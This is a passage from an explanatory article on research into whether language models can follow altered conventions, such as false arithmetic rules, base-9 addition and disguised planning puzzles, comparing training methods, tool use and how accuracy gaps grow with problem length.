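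Together, these tests are good evidence that the new meanings help QwQ solve the puzzles. But the effects are small compared with QwQ's 61-point gap, and the study covers only one model and one kind of puzzle. Some shuffled versions also improved accuracy in later layers, which the researchers can't yet explain.

### Training a model that 4+6=12

Prompts leave a model's connection strengths unchanged, but further training can give it a new default. In *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 examples of false arithmetic. They then tested whether the models would apply the false rules to word problems, which were not part of the training. If 4+6=12, for example, a farmer who has 4 cows and buys 6 more should have 12.

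One kind of training changed what the digits meant. If 1 is written as 2, 2 as 3 and so on, then 22×3=66 becomes 33×4=77. The models learned to do such calculations with over 90% accuracy, and generally scored over 80% on the word problems. They had to give the answer without writing "33×4=" first, so they couldn't turn the word problem into a written calculation they had seen in training.

A model could still succeed by translating the digits into ordinary numbers, calculating as usual, and translating the answer back. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also changed the operations. In one version, $a+b$ meant $a+b+3$, so a model had to recognise that a word problem about buying cows requires addition before it could apply the new rule. The models carried these rules over to word problems too.

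The rules also carried over to images. After text-only training on false rules, Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that can process images, correctly applied those rules to 91.5% of sums shown as images. It had scored 96% on image sums under ordinary rules.

Complicated rules carried over to word problems less well, especially in small models. When addition meant $a^2+b$, accuracy on word problems was 20 points lower than on plain sums for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 62 points lower for a 3-billion-parameter one. The researchers conclude that models both reason and recite, because merely reciting sums learned in training would not carry over to word problems.

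This is good evidence that these models use some of the same mechanisms for word problems and plain sums. It is weaker evidence about following a changed convention on request, because the training replaced the usual rule with another that the model then applied by habit. A model trained this way may have just as much trouble when prompted to go back to ordinary addition. Training on several rules doesn't necessarily solve this, since O'Brien and colleagues found that learning eight altered rules helped with some new rules and hurt with others.

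### Rewarding right answers in ordinary maths

Developers usually train models on ordinary problems, hoping the skill will carry over. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then gave the models problems with an openly stated false rule, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, so that 2+3×4 would be 20 instead of 14.

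The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. The larger model had the larger gap in percentage points, but both kept about 55% of their accuracy.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the altered problems, and some may have been faulty. Three PhD students checked 50 of them and judged about 95% solvable and 93% unambiguous, so faulty problems probably explain only a small part of the drop. The altered problems may also be harder, since a false rule can make the calculations messier.

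Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe one case in which the model ignored the new order of operations entirely. They conclude that it recites knowledge rather than reasoning flexibly. This conclusion seems too strong, because the model correctly applied a false rule in about two-fifths of the problems. They don't report how the models did on the altered problems before the training, so we know that reinforcement learning on ordinary maths didn't close the gap, but not whether it widened or narrowed it. In Jang and colleagues' puzzles, some reasoning models did worse when they reasoned for longer, so we can't assume that longer reasoning helps.

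### Training for causal questions

*Executable Counterfactuals* compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. But its questions are counterfactual in the causal sense, so they involve inferring something hidden about a past event rather than working under a changed convention.

For example, a short program takes a known number $x$ and a hidden number $r$. When $x$ is above 15, the program returns $x+r$ if $r$ is less than 5, and $x \times r$ otherwise. Suppose it returned 23 for $x=20$. To find what it would have returned for $x=30$ with the same $r$, we first have to work out that $r$ was 3, and then run the program again to get 33.

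The researchers trained small Qwen models on programs that choose between cases. In supervised training, the models imitated the reasoning of a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own reasoning and earned a reward only for correct final answers. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. An answer counted as correct only if it listed every possible result.

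| Type of program | Before training (%) | Supervised (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer, with more cases | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| "While" loops, absent from training | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Supervised training helped with longer programs and slightly with extra hidden numbers, but made the model worse on loops. It did not help with word problems, where reinforcement learning did. In the smallest model, however, supervised training raised accuracy on the familiar kind of program to 44.4%, compared with 20.2% for reinforcement learning. The best score on loops among all the small trained models was only about 10%.

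These results suggest that training models by rewarding correct answers may produce a more general skill than training them to imitate solutions. It is an open question whether this is also true for base-9 sums or ThonPy. The newest models still have trouble with causal questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about what would happen if some fact about the world were different. All were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical questions, where the consequences tend to follow from more stable mechanisms.

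### Handing the work to a program

Running code can remove much of the difficulty of an altered task. For example, a model can use Python to add 27 and 62 in base 9 without knowing any base-9 digit sums. The call `int("27", 9)` converts the base-9 number 27 to its decimal value, 25. The model can convert 62 in the same way, add the two values, and write a few more lines to convert the total, 81, back to base 9, which gives 100.

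To write that program, the model still has to account for the change of base. But a correct answer doesn't show that it could have solved the problem without code, just as generating Brainfuck programs with Python doesn't show that agents could write them directly. In the shuffled-alphabet problems that Webb and colleagues used, GPT-4 could use code to find the letters' positions, but it still had to work out the analogy itself.

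In Mystery Blocksworld, a model with access to a planner could get a perfect score just by copying the rules into the planner's format, without working out what "attack" means.

Tools also have their own conventions. If a model runs a ThonPy program in ordinary Python, Python will count from 0 and may return the wrong answer. The model has to translate the program first, which requires following the changed rule at every index. Code is also little help with the altered egg riddle, because a model that thinks to subtract five from six has already noticed that the familiar answer doesn't apply.

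### Has the gap shrunk or moved?

A remedy can appear to close a gap because the test is too easy. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 99.9% of the time under the usual convention and 99% of the time under an altered one. The table shows its chance of getting the whole problem right.

| Steps | Usual version (%) | Altered version (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8 | 98.0 | 1.8 |
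| 50 | 95.1 | 60.5 | 34.6 |
| 500 | 60.6 | 0.7 | 59.9 |

In these invented figures, the same model appears to have almost no gap in the first row and a very large one in the last. To tell whether a remedy has narrowed the gap, we need to compare both versions at several lengths, including some at which the usual version is no longer easy.

One way to measure the improvement is to find the number of columns at which accuracy falls to half. If we again assume that the steps are independent, GPT-4's score of 38.6% in base 9 implies that its accuracy would fall to half between one and two columns. With sixteen examples, this would happen at about eleven columns. That would be a real improvement, but GPT-4 would still fail at most long base-9 sums.

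There are signs of such a shift in reasoning models. o1-preview did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but some of the difference returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. In Blocksworld, o1-preview scored 97.8% on problems with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps, but its accuracy fell quickly on 110 harder problems with ordinary names. It therefore had trouble with larger problems as well as disguised ones, and testing disguised problems at only one size can't show how the two difficulties combine.

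Newer models do much better on the ordinary version. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used 45 Blocksworld problems from a 2023 planning competition. GPT-5 solved 21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34, while three classical planners solved between 26 and 29.

The study also disguised the names in its competition planning problems, which came from Blocksworld and seven other domains. GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with ordinary names but none with disguised names. The same model had solved 18% of Kharlapenko and colleagues' four-block puzzles under mystery names.
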